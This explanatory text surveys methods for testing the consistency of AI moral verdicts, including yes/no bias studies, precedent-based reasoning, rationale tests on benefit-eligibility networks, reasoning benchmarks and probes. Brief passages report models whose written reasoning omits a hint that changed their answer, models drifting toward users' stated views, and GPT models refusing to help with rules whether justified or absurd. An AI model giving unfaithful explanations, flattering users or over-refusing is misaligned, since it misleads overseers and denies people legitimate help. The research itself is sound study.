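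We can try this on the small network from the promise example. Its final weights were 1 for preventing an injury, 1 for a warning, 1 for a serious loss and −2 for making money. It gets case B right, with a total of 1 − 2 = −1. If we add a serious loss to B, the act becomes worse, but the total rises to 0 and the network no longer gives a verdict. It fails the test because its weight on a serious loss is positive. The second network, which began with a different weight and ended with 3, 1, 0 and −2, passes on all 16 cases. A serious loss has no effect on its verdicts, which also seems wrong, but the constraint allows a factor to make no difference.

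For larger systems, we only need to compare pairs of cases that differ in one factor, because any larger change is a series of such steps. Four factors give 32 such pairs, but 20 give more than ten million, so we would have to test a sample or use a solver such as Z3.

A failure may also come from a flaw in the test. The constraint relies on each factor always favouring the same verdict. Van Woerkom's team repeats a counterexample from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor: heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day could be a reason to go. This is the holism that particularists describe. The warning that amounts to a threat is a moral example, and a classifier that labelled it as wrongdoing would fail the test even though its verdict was correct. We could repair the description by listing the threat as a separate factor, but only after noticing the problem. A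 violation is therefore best treated as a reason to examine the two cases.

### Precedents for machine ethics

Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit propose giving machines moral knowledge in the form of precedents. The summary of Canavotto's talk in Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), *Normative Reasoning for AI*, describes a hybrid method based on the reason model, with a robot childminder as a possible application. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), Canavotto emphasises that different people can build up the norms bit by bit, in response to particular circumstances. The idea comes from Horty's view, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, that common-law courts gradually create a shared ranking of reasons more than they make and modify rules.

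Suppose a child's parents once let her stay up late on a school night because her grandmother was visiting. If the child asks the robot to let her stay up during another visit, and there is no new reason against it, the robot must say yes. If the child has a fever this time, the precedent does not determine the answer. A cautious designer could have the robot ask a parent, then store the answer with the reason for it. Nobody would have to write a complete theory of childcare in advance, and the robot could explain each verdict by citing a decision the parents had made.

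The method sits between generalism and particularism. The robot learns from particular cases, but anyone can read the ranking of reasons it has learned. Unlike a network's weights, this ranking contains no more than the decisions support. However, the robot may have to ask a lot of questions at first. In the promise example, seven of the 16 cases were still open after three decisions.

The robot must also recognise a fever or a visitor, and it could misjudge these just as the nursing-home robot could misjudge whether a user is dressed. Parents may disagree with each other, and Canavotto's rule for inconsistent precedents would then let the robot choose either parent's answer, which is unlikely to satisfy both.

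A harder problem is why anyone should follow a precedent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that theorists disagree about the rational basis for arguments from precedent, and even about whether they have one. Courts can at least point to the value of predictable law, which may justify following a slightly mistaken decision. A family may want the same predictability about bedtimes. But if the parents once allowed something cruel, consistency gives them no reason to allow it again, and a robot that treated their decision as binding would repeat the mistake until someone removed the precedent.

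## Measuring contradictions in language-model verdicts

A simple way to look for contradictions is to ask about the same choice twice, in words that call for opposite answers. Suppose you must either keep a promise or break it. A model that answers "no" to "Do you keep the promise?" and "no" to "Do you break the promise?" has ruled out both options.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) uses reworded questions to compare models with people. In the first of its four studies, several models and a representative sample of 285 people in the US responded to 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

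In the second study, which included 474 people, most models leaned towards answering "no", so their decisions and advice reversed when the question was reworded. People showed no such bias. GPT-4o was an exception among the models, according to a preprint of the study, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and had 491 human participants. The models again showed both biases, and PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people again showed neither. In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the further training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes the biases.

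Only the second bias, a preference for the word "no", produces contradictions. Someone who favours inaction may believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which is a respectable moral view. A preference for "no" is harder to defend, because the wording of the question determines which act "no" supports. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases a model should have is itself an ethical decision. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on trolley problems changed people's judgments, and that people underestimated its influence.

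### What a flipped question measures

When a model answers "no", it rejects what the question proposes, but it also writes the word "no" and chooses the option usually listed second in the instructions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes a set of tests designed to separate these three things.

Huang took 20 dilemmas from the materials of Cheung and colleagues and rewrote one of them. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. There were about 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation.

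In the basic test, the model reads a dilemma and then a question that begins "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE", followed by the greater-good option. It must answer yes or no. We write p₊ for the probability that it supports the greater-good option when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ for the probability that it does so when "no" expresses support. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the model's stance, from −1 (always against the greater-good option) to 1 (always for it), and b measures its bias towards the word "yes".

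Suppose a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 90% of the time and "no" to the "oppose" question 30% of the time. Then p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, so z is 0.2 and b is 0.6. The model leans slightly towards the greater-good option but has a strong bias towards "yes". Asking only the first question would show 90% support, while asking only the second would show 30%.

The difference between how often the model answers "yes" to the two questions is the stance, which is easy to mistake for the bias. In this example the rates are 90% and 70%, so the stance is 0.2.

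| Behaviour | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports the greater-good option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of contradiction measures something different from the bias b, because random answers have no bias but contradict each other half the time. In the worked example, the model answers "yes" to both questions in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs and "no" to both in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so 66% of pairs are contradictory. The bias is the share of "yes" pairs minus the share of "no" pairs, 63% − 3% = 60%.

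Someone can answer "no" to both questions without contradiction if they neither approve of an act nor oppose it. Huang treats the questions as opposites but gives reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. For example, when the models could answer in their own words, they nearly always chose a side.

### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the printed order, so that the instructions asked for "no or yes":

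word effect = ½ × (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first)

position effect = ½ × (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first)

If b is 0.6 with "yes" first and 0.2 with "no" first, the word effect is 0.4 and the position effect is 0.2.

The word "yes" is still both a particular word and a way of affirming what the question proposes, so Huang replaced the words with letters, for instance by telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. The tests varied the verb, the meaning of each letter and the printed order, which gives eight combinations. Huang uses "verdict attachment" to mean a model's tendency to choose whichever letter affirms the proposal, whether the question says "approve" or "oppose".

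The table shows three models with reasoning off. The second column is b with "yes" printed first, which is the sum of the word and position effects. Negative numbers mean a preference for "no" or for the option printed last.

| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 (not significant) |
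| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 | +0.42 |

To score −0.91, Sonnet must have answered "no" to both questions in at least 91% of pairs. However, its figures come from only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four answers, because the rest included an answer that the scoring program could not read.

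Luna would pass a test that only flipped the question, even one that balanced the printed order. Yet with letters it had the largest verdict effect of any configuration, and the effect reappeared when Huang used other symbols. Huang also tried a larger change, rewriting the whole question to propose the opposite course, as in the example about keeping or breaking a promise, instead of only switching "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict effect then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a range of uncertainty that included zero, while its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna responds to one kind of rewording, and we shouldn't treat it as a fixed trait of the model.

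These rewritten questions included some from Cheung and colleagues and others in the same style. Haiku correctly gave opposite answers to the two questions in only 6% of pairs when the instructions asked for "yes or no", but in 67% when they asked for "no or yes". Sonnet improved from 6% to 21%, and Luna hardly changed. Some of the "no" bias in earlier models may also have been a preference for the last option, though these results can't establish that.

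Reasoning reduced the largest biases. When "yes" came first, letting Sonnet 4.5 reason moved its bias about 0.70 closer to zero. But GPT-5.4 mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning and was +0.11 with more. Luna's bias on the flipped question stayed about the same, while its verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Researchers also need to check that a model actually reasoned, because Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls at the low reasoning setting.

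### Recovering a stable stance

A biased answer doesn't mean that the model has no stable stance. Huang also asked the models to rate each option, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and option. Some scales ran from 0 to 10 and others from 0 to 100, and the high end could mean either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, we can calculate:

θ = average rating of the greater-good option − average rating of the alternative

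Like z, θ runs from −1 to 1. It typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the question, depending on the configuration, which is small compared with a yes-or-no bias of 0.91.

In a third method, the models wrote what they would do in their own words, and two other language models classified the answers. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer, although they sometimes disagreed about whether an answer contained a decision. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and z.

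This is good evidence that all three methods detect something stable, but a correlation shows only that they rank the dilemmas similarly. The correlation would be just as high if writing freely made a model more willing to break rules in every dilemma. The free-text results also leave out Haiku, one of the models with the largest biases.

A model's stance can be stable but unusual. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial option far above the alternative (θ = +0.99), whereas the other models rated it far below. Gemini's written explanations and free-text decisions agreed with its ratings. It therefore disagreed morally with the other models, and a test for contradictions should not count that disagreement as an error.

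### Why close cases matter

Wording has little effect when a model strongly favours one option. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), m measures how far the wording shifts the model, and s measures how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.73 and p₋ is 0.27, so b is 0.46. On a dilemma with θ = 0.8, p₊ is 0.99 and p₋ is 0.95, so b is only 0.04, even though the model is equally susceptible to wording in both cases.

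Almost any model could look consistent if asked only about clear cases, such as those in ETHICS. In Huang's tests, Gemini 3 Flash had little overall bias, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, also had little bias even though 17 of the 18 were close calls for it, so its result is much better evidence of consistency.

Huang tested the curve by using it to predict Haiku's biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at the answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the actual one −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the actual one −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The curve explains why close cases matter, but we can't yet use it to predict which case will produce a contradiction.

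### Contradictions between explanations

Models often explain their verdicts, and the explanations can conflict too. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for such conflicts by translating answers into modal logic, using operators for necessity and possibility as well as deontic operators.

Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the style of each of three ethical theories: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, which emphasises duties. Three models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated the answers, and Nokhiz and colleagues compared answers that came from the same model and concerned the same scenario and theory.

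The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from the duty-based prompts about a woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole experiment, the results for individual models and scenarios add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because the prompts in a group were often about different acts. One question was whether it is morally correct to lie to the woman, with the lie described as a violation of a universal duty. Another was whether it is correct to tell her the truth, with honesty described as rigid adherence to a rule. Someone can consistently answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The prompts also included arguments for different conclusions, so a model's answers might change because it is easily swayed rather than because it holds contradictory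 principles.

The translations cause further problems. In one of Llama's answers about the dementia case, whether the choice is right depends on motives and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Both statements could be true, so they don't contradict each other, but Nokhiz and colleagues present them as an inconsistency because the conditions differ.

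A second example concerns a library manager who must divide funds between busy branches and small ones. Llama wrote in one answer that supporting the small branches was "morally justifiable", and in another that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable from a utilitarian perspective. These answers are compatible if each policy is merely permissible. They conflict only because the translation made supporting the small branches an obligation.

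The models were also small. They were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B (7B means 7 billion adjustable weights). Each model answered each prompt once, so we can't tell how often its answers to the same prompt would conflict. The study is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about how often language models contradict themselves. A better version would use the same symbols for the same claims in every answer and check the answers for contradictions with a solver such as Z3.

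### Paraphrases, languages and rankings

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to prompt changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results. Huang's stable ratings suggest, however, that researchers can often recover a newer model's stance by varying the presentation and averaging the responses.

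Paraphrases are harder to judge than labels because they may change the meaning. In Huang's rating questions, the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for about 45% of the variation between versions, and the choice of scale for only 2% to 3%. But an act can be acceptable without being one you should do, so some of that variation may be reasonable. (Madur's sets of scenarios changed a person's race or income, which alters the facts of the case as well as the words.)

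Translation raises the same difficulty. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages. How closely the models matched human preferences varied considerably between languages. People's preferences also vary between countries, so this doesn't by itself show that the models contradicted themselves. To test for contradictions, we would have to compare a model's verdicts on the same dilemma in different languages, after bilingual readers had confirmed that the translations describe the same facts.

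Tests of rankings have given more encouraging results. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for cycles in their preferences. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. But the researchers averaged over the order of the two outcomes, so their test does not count contradictions caused by order. The rankings could also be objectionable, since some implied that lives in certain countries were worth more than lives in others.

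### How to run a sound test

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these studies.

1. Decide in advance which answers would contradict each other. "Is breaking this promise permissible?" and "Is breaking this promise impermissible?" call for opposite answers. "Is it required?" and "Is it impermissible?" do not, because an act can be neither.
2. Include close cases. In the promise example, these might include case D, where breaking the promise prevents an injury but causes a serious loss and makes money for the promise-breaker.
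3. Vary the question, the printed order and the meaning of the labels in every combination. With two versions of each, this takes eight prompts per case.
4. Repeat each prompt in new conversations. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10%, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time, so the same rate of disagreement between paraphrases would be no evidence that wording matters.
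5. Collect ratings and free-text answers too. Let whoever classifies the free text record that an answer contains no clear decision.
6. Report z and b for each case, along with the number of unreadable answers. Check those answers by hand, since the scoring program may have rejected a clear verdict because of its formatting.
7. Compare the stable verdicts across cases, for example with the a fortiori constraint.

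Twenty cases with ten repetitions of each prompt would take 1,600 calls, plus the ratings and free text. More repetitions improve the estimate for each case, but they don't replace more cases. Huang's main analysis has 1.35 million trials but only 18 dilemmas from which to generalise.

A pass would show that the model's verdicts on these cases were unaffected by our changes to the questions and consistent in the ways we checked, but not that the verdicts were right. The result would apply only to the version and settings we tested, because companies can change a model after its release. Even for that version, finding no contradictions in 20 randomly chosen cases would be compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 14%. We would need about 300 cases without a contradiction to lower that limit to 1%.

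## Checking that the right features produced the verdict

A system can give correct, consistent verdicts while responding to the wrong features. For example, the small network trained on three promises correctly condemned case X, but it counted the other person's serious loss in the act's favour. We could see the mistake because the network had only four weights. With a larger system, we need another way to tell whether it has learned the rationale, meaning the conditions that justify a verdict, or only cues that usually accompany those conditions. It helps to start with an artificial problem whose rationale somebody has written down in full.

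### A benefit with six conditions

In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, and trained neural networks to decide who should get it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated his experiment. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

1. They are of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
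2. They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have less than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve features describe these facts. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones and trained his networks on 2,400 invented applicants, half of them eligible. The networks classified about 99% of new applicants correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. When an applicant met every condition except the one on distance, they still classified the applicant as eligible.

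The networks could do this because of how Bench-Capon generated the ineligible applicants. He made each one fail a chosen condition and filled in the other features mostly at random, so on average they failed about four conditions. Consider an applicant who is meant to fail on distance. The chance that their random features satisfy the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital is:

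6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 ≈ 0.014

A network that ignored distance would therefore still reject almost 99% of these applicants for some other reason. Bench-Capon found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of all cases.

He then made a harder set in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that ignored two conditions but applied the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so these networks must also have applied some of the other four imprecisely.

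Steging and colleagues added test sets that each isolate one condition. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only age and gender determine the right answer. The distance test works the same way. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of networks with one hidden layer. "Mixed failures" means ineligible applicants could fail several conditions, and "single failures" means each failed exactly one.

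| Training cases | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 with mixed failures | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 with single failures | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 with mixed failures | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 with single failures | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A network could score 50% on the distance test by labeling everyone eligible. It could score 57.5% on the age test by labeling everyone ineligible, which is higher than the first network's score.

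The choice of training cases mattered more than their number. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did much better on the tests of age and distance than networks trained on 50,000 mixed ones. But the first group did slightly worse on the mixed-failure test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have picked the wrong network.

An accuracy score also doesn't show what thresholds a network has learned. After training on single failures, Bench-Capon's networks treated women as old enough from about age 45 and men from about 50. Steging and colleagues found this kind of error by plotting the network's output against age. With 50,000 single-failure cases, their own networks put the thresholds at 60 for women and 65 for men.

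When the problem included only the conditions on age and distance, with no irrelevant features, the networks learned both conditions almost perfectly from either kind of training case. Ineligible applicants could now fail at most two conditions, so a network had fewer chances to correctly reject them for the wrong reason.

### A real legal rule

Steging and colleagues also tested networks on part of Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must repair damage they have caused. They wrote the law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features, and those features allow 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of these cases learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities, still scored roughly 96% to 98% on the full set.

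One condition, imputability, requires that the act can be attributed to the person, for instance because they were at fault. On a test that isolated this condition, the networks with less training data scored 91% to 94%. However, 87.5% of the test cases met the condition, so a network that ignored it would have scored 87.5%. The networks made most of their mistakes on the people the condition should protect, by wrongly finding that they had a duty to repair. Steging and colleagues report this error in 87.5% of the cases that did not meet the condition, but the accuracy scores imply a lower figure, between about half and three-quarters.

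The method resembles unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. It works with any classifier, but whoever writes the tests has to know the conditions.

### Isolating features in moral cases

There is no agreed list of conditions for moral verdicts, but collections of clear moral cases probably have the same weakness as Bench-Capon's first set. An act that almost everyone condemns often has several things wrong with it. If someone breaks a promise for money, gives no warning and leaves a friend with a serious loss, a classifier could classify the act as wrong based on the money alone. To find out whether it did, we would need to test it on cases with just one of these faults.

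Such cases require less agreement than a full moral theory does. We need only agree, for example, that a serious loss to the other person does not make breaking a promise better. A particularist may doubt that this is always true, so it makes sense to test each factor in several situations.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes an experiment that separates the existence of a rule from a good reason to obey it, two features that usually go together. Lazar and colleagues asked models to help people get round rules, some justified and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both cases, while xAI's Grok helped with almost everything. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. The GPT models would have looked excellent if the researchers had used only justified rules, as would Grok if they had used only bad ones. However,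 a refusal may not reflect a model's moral verdict, because a company may train its model to refuse requests that the model would classify as permissible.

### The facsimile problem

A language model may have been trained on a dilemma and many philosophers' answers to it. As a result, it may imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Julia Haas and colleagues called the "facsimile problem" in *Nature* in 2026. Their proposal distinguishes moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This explanation comes from UAB Reporter (2026), published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of Haas's co-authors works.

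Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed to expose imitation. In one example, which involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships, a model that relies on surface resemblance might condemn the case as incest even though it involves no sex. They also recommend asking about the same case in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open response.

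The third part of the proposal is to vary details that should matter and details that should not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference. A good test needs both kinds of change, because a model that condemned every lie would pass the day-of-the-week test, and a model that changed its answer at random would often pass the surprise-party test.

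Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), including Haas, applied some of these ideas in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They took 200 dilemmas, each with an argument for an act and an argument against it, and simulated 48,000 conversations with four models. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated every final answer, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

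Relevant new facts usually changed the models' ratings, while remarks about the weather had no effect. In one dilemma, a model advised a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replied that they had no wifi and were leaving in two hours. In everyday dilemmas, facts like this moved the average rating by up to 0.66. Claude Opus 4.6 responded less than the other models, especially to new reasons in favour of an act in dilemmas about risky behaviour by AI systems. This could be rigidity or sensible caution, and the ratings don't show which.

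The models did worse when only the presentation changed. Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and presenting them in separate messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. When the arguments came separately, the models tended to favour the later one. Tennant and colleagues compare this to getting 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is fair, but they did not measure how often repeating an identical conversation would change the recommendation, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

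Models may also overlook relevant features when a story contains a lot of irrelevant detail. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people. On 12 published cases, no model did significantly worse than non-experts on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. On 12 new cases with irrelevant details added, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the morally relevant features.

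This result now seems out of date. According to Lazar, a later test by some of the same researchers used 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, unrelated chat or deliberate distractions. Newer models identified largely the same features with and without these additions. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly. Even a model that lists the relevant features correctly could base its verdict on something else.

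### Scoring the reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that most evaluations ask whether models match human judgments. An alternative is to grade the reasoning. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for marking the reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with an average of 23 for each. In a dilemma about an AI chess tutor, for example, good reasoning should connect students' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they will play worse in a coming tournament. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, which is negative if it describes a fault. In effect, the score is:

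score = weight of satisfied criteria ÷ total weight

The score uses the absolute value of each weight, and a negative criterion counts as met when the reasoning avoids the fault it describes. If the weights are 3, 2 and −3, reasoning that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault scores (3 + 3) ÷ 8, or 75%.

The language model GPT-oss-120b graded the written reasoning of 14 models, including itself, on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. Their overall scores had little correlation with their results in mathematics or coding.

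It is hard to judge how poor a score of 47.9% is without knowing how well people would do. *MoReBench* asked experts to write high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, mainly to check whether the criteria favoured one conclusion over another. The experts averaged 0.53 out of 1 for one set of conclusions and 0.55 for the other. The difference was not significant, and both averages suggest that good reasoning can miss many of the criteria.

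In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reached a more favourable view from the same data. They point out that the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote open-ended answers. When they gave three leading models the experts' task on 100 dilemmas, the models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the experts had included. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68.2% to 71.9%.

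Zhu and Lazar also found that many criteria demanded a particular line of argument or combined several requirements, although the experts had been instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites for the criteria that broke this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the rewrites, and 44% of the criteria changed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

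They are right that the original scores are poor evidence of bad reasoning. The new scores hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones, so they are also fairly poor evidence of good reasoning. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small and old model, covered 81.2% of the experts' criteria with its lists. After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. These tests may mostly measure whether a model mentions familiar considerations, which is easy to do in a long list.

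Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. No method of grading written reasoning could settle this alone, because a model can mention a consideration that had no effect on its verdict. Similarly, Pat agreed that the beach would be crowded but turned down the swim for another reason.

### Looking inside the model

Guarini analyzed his network's state space in an early attempt to look inside a moral classifier and find out what it had learned. Researchers now do this with language models, mainly through probes and interventions. A probe is a calculation that reads a feature from a model's internal activity. An intervention changes that activity to see whether the model's answer changes too.

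Probes and interventions can give different results. Each of Bench-Capon's networks received the distance to the hospital as an input, so a probe might well find that distance in the hidden units even if the network's answer never depended on it. Only an intervention could show whether the network used the distance.

Oh and Demberg mention earlier work by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, who found a "moral direction" in the internal spaces of language models. Phrases' positions along this direction matched people's judgments of them fairly well. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, looked for such a direction and then intervened on it. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, and calculated:

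d = average activity for good acts − average activity for bad acts

A new sentence's position along d then indicates how good or bad the model represents the act as being. They found directions for grammatical correctness and price in the same way.

They mainly asked whether models keep these three kinds of value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very wrong to very good, and varied the number of grammatical errors in each. In a second set, they added a background object that was cheap or expensive, such as a nurse's watch. People's moral ratings were almost unrelated to their ratings of grammar.

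Some models confused morality with grammar or price. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water in villages. Its price ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act but at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's actual price. The commercial models kept grammar separate from morality, but morality affected the price ratings of some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano.

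The confusion ran almost entirely in one direction. Moral ratings stayed close to people's and hardly changed with grammar or price. This is reassuring about moral verdicts, though many other irrelevant features could affect them.

The researchers then reversed the model's activity along d:

new activity = activity − 2 × (part of the activity that lies along d)

In Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to as low as 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral direction had been interfering with judgments about price. Removing the activity along d, by subtracting it once instead of twice, had no reliable effect. Cho and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the model may store moral information in more than one place.

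Finding a moral direction may show that the model represents an act as bad, but not whether this is because the act harms someone, breaks a promise or is described with a word like "counterfeit". To find out which feature produced the verdict, we would need a separate direction for each and would have to change them one at a time.

### Why a model's explanation is not enough

A model's explanation of its verdict may not describe how it reached that verdict, though asking for one is much easier than testing which features it used. The same network generates the explanation, and training usually rewards explanations that people find convincing, without anyone checking them against the process that produced the answer.

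In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' written reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Both models are now old and the questions were not about morality, but the method would work equally well with moral dilemmas.

Tennant and colleagues found something similar in moral conversations. When the user said at the start what they thought they should do, the GPT and Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the rating scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. The explanations also used more language that justified what the user already wanted to do, especially in the reply immediately after the user gave their view. If the user's opinion changed the verdict and the explanation cites only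 the merits of the act, the explanation leaves out part of the cause.

A user's opinion is sometimes relevant, however. One of the dilemmas in *MoReBench*, from which Tennant and colleagues took their cases, is whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. Someone who says they should not eat it may be revealing how unpleasant they would find it. A small shift towards their view could then be reasonable.

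*MoReBench* offers only weak evidence that reasoning a model writes before its verdict is more trustworthy than an explanation it gives afterwards. Models with better reasoning had somewhat better final answers, with a correlation of 0.47 when the scores took length into account and 0.21 when they did not, but neither result was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation between models would not show that a particular piece of reasoning led to a particular answer. For many commercial models, researchers also see only a summary of the reasoning. Madur also found that models often change the ethical framework they cite without changing the verdict.

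### Combining the tests

An explanation is more useful if we treat it as a prediction. Suppose a model's verdict on case B, where the promise-breaker gave warning but made money, is "impermissible", and its explanation cites the money. If we remove the money, the verdict should change to "permissible". If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Lazar makes a related argument for testing coherence. A model can easily invent a justification for either side of one dilemma, but if its justifications fit together across many cases, we can be more confident that they reflect what influences its verdicts.

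Removing a factor that matters doesn't always change the verdict. In case X, the promise-breaker makes money and also causes a serious loss, and the loss alone may be enough to condemn the act. The networks' mistakes went unnoticed with Bench-Capon's first set of applicants for the same reason. We should therefore also test each factor alone and ask for ratings, which may change even when the verdict doesn't.

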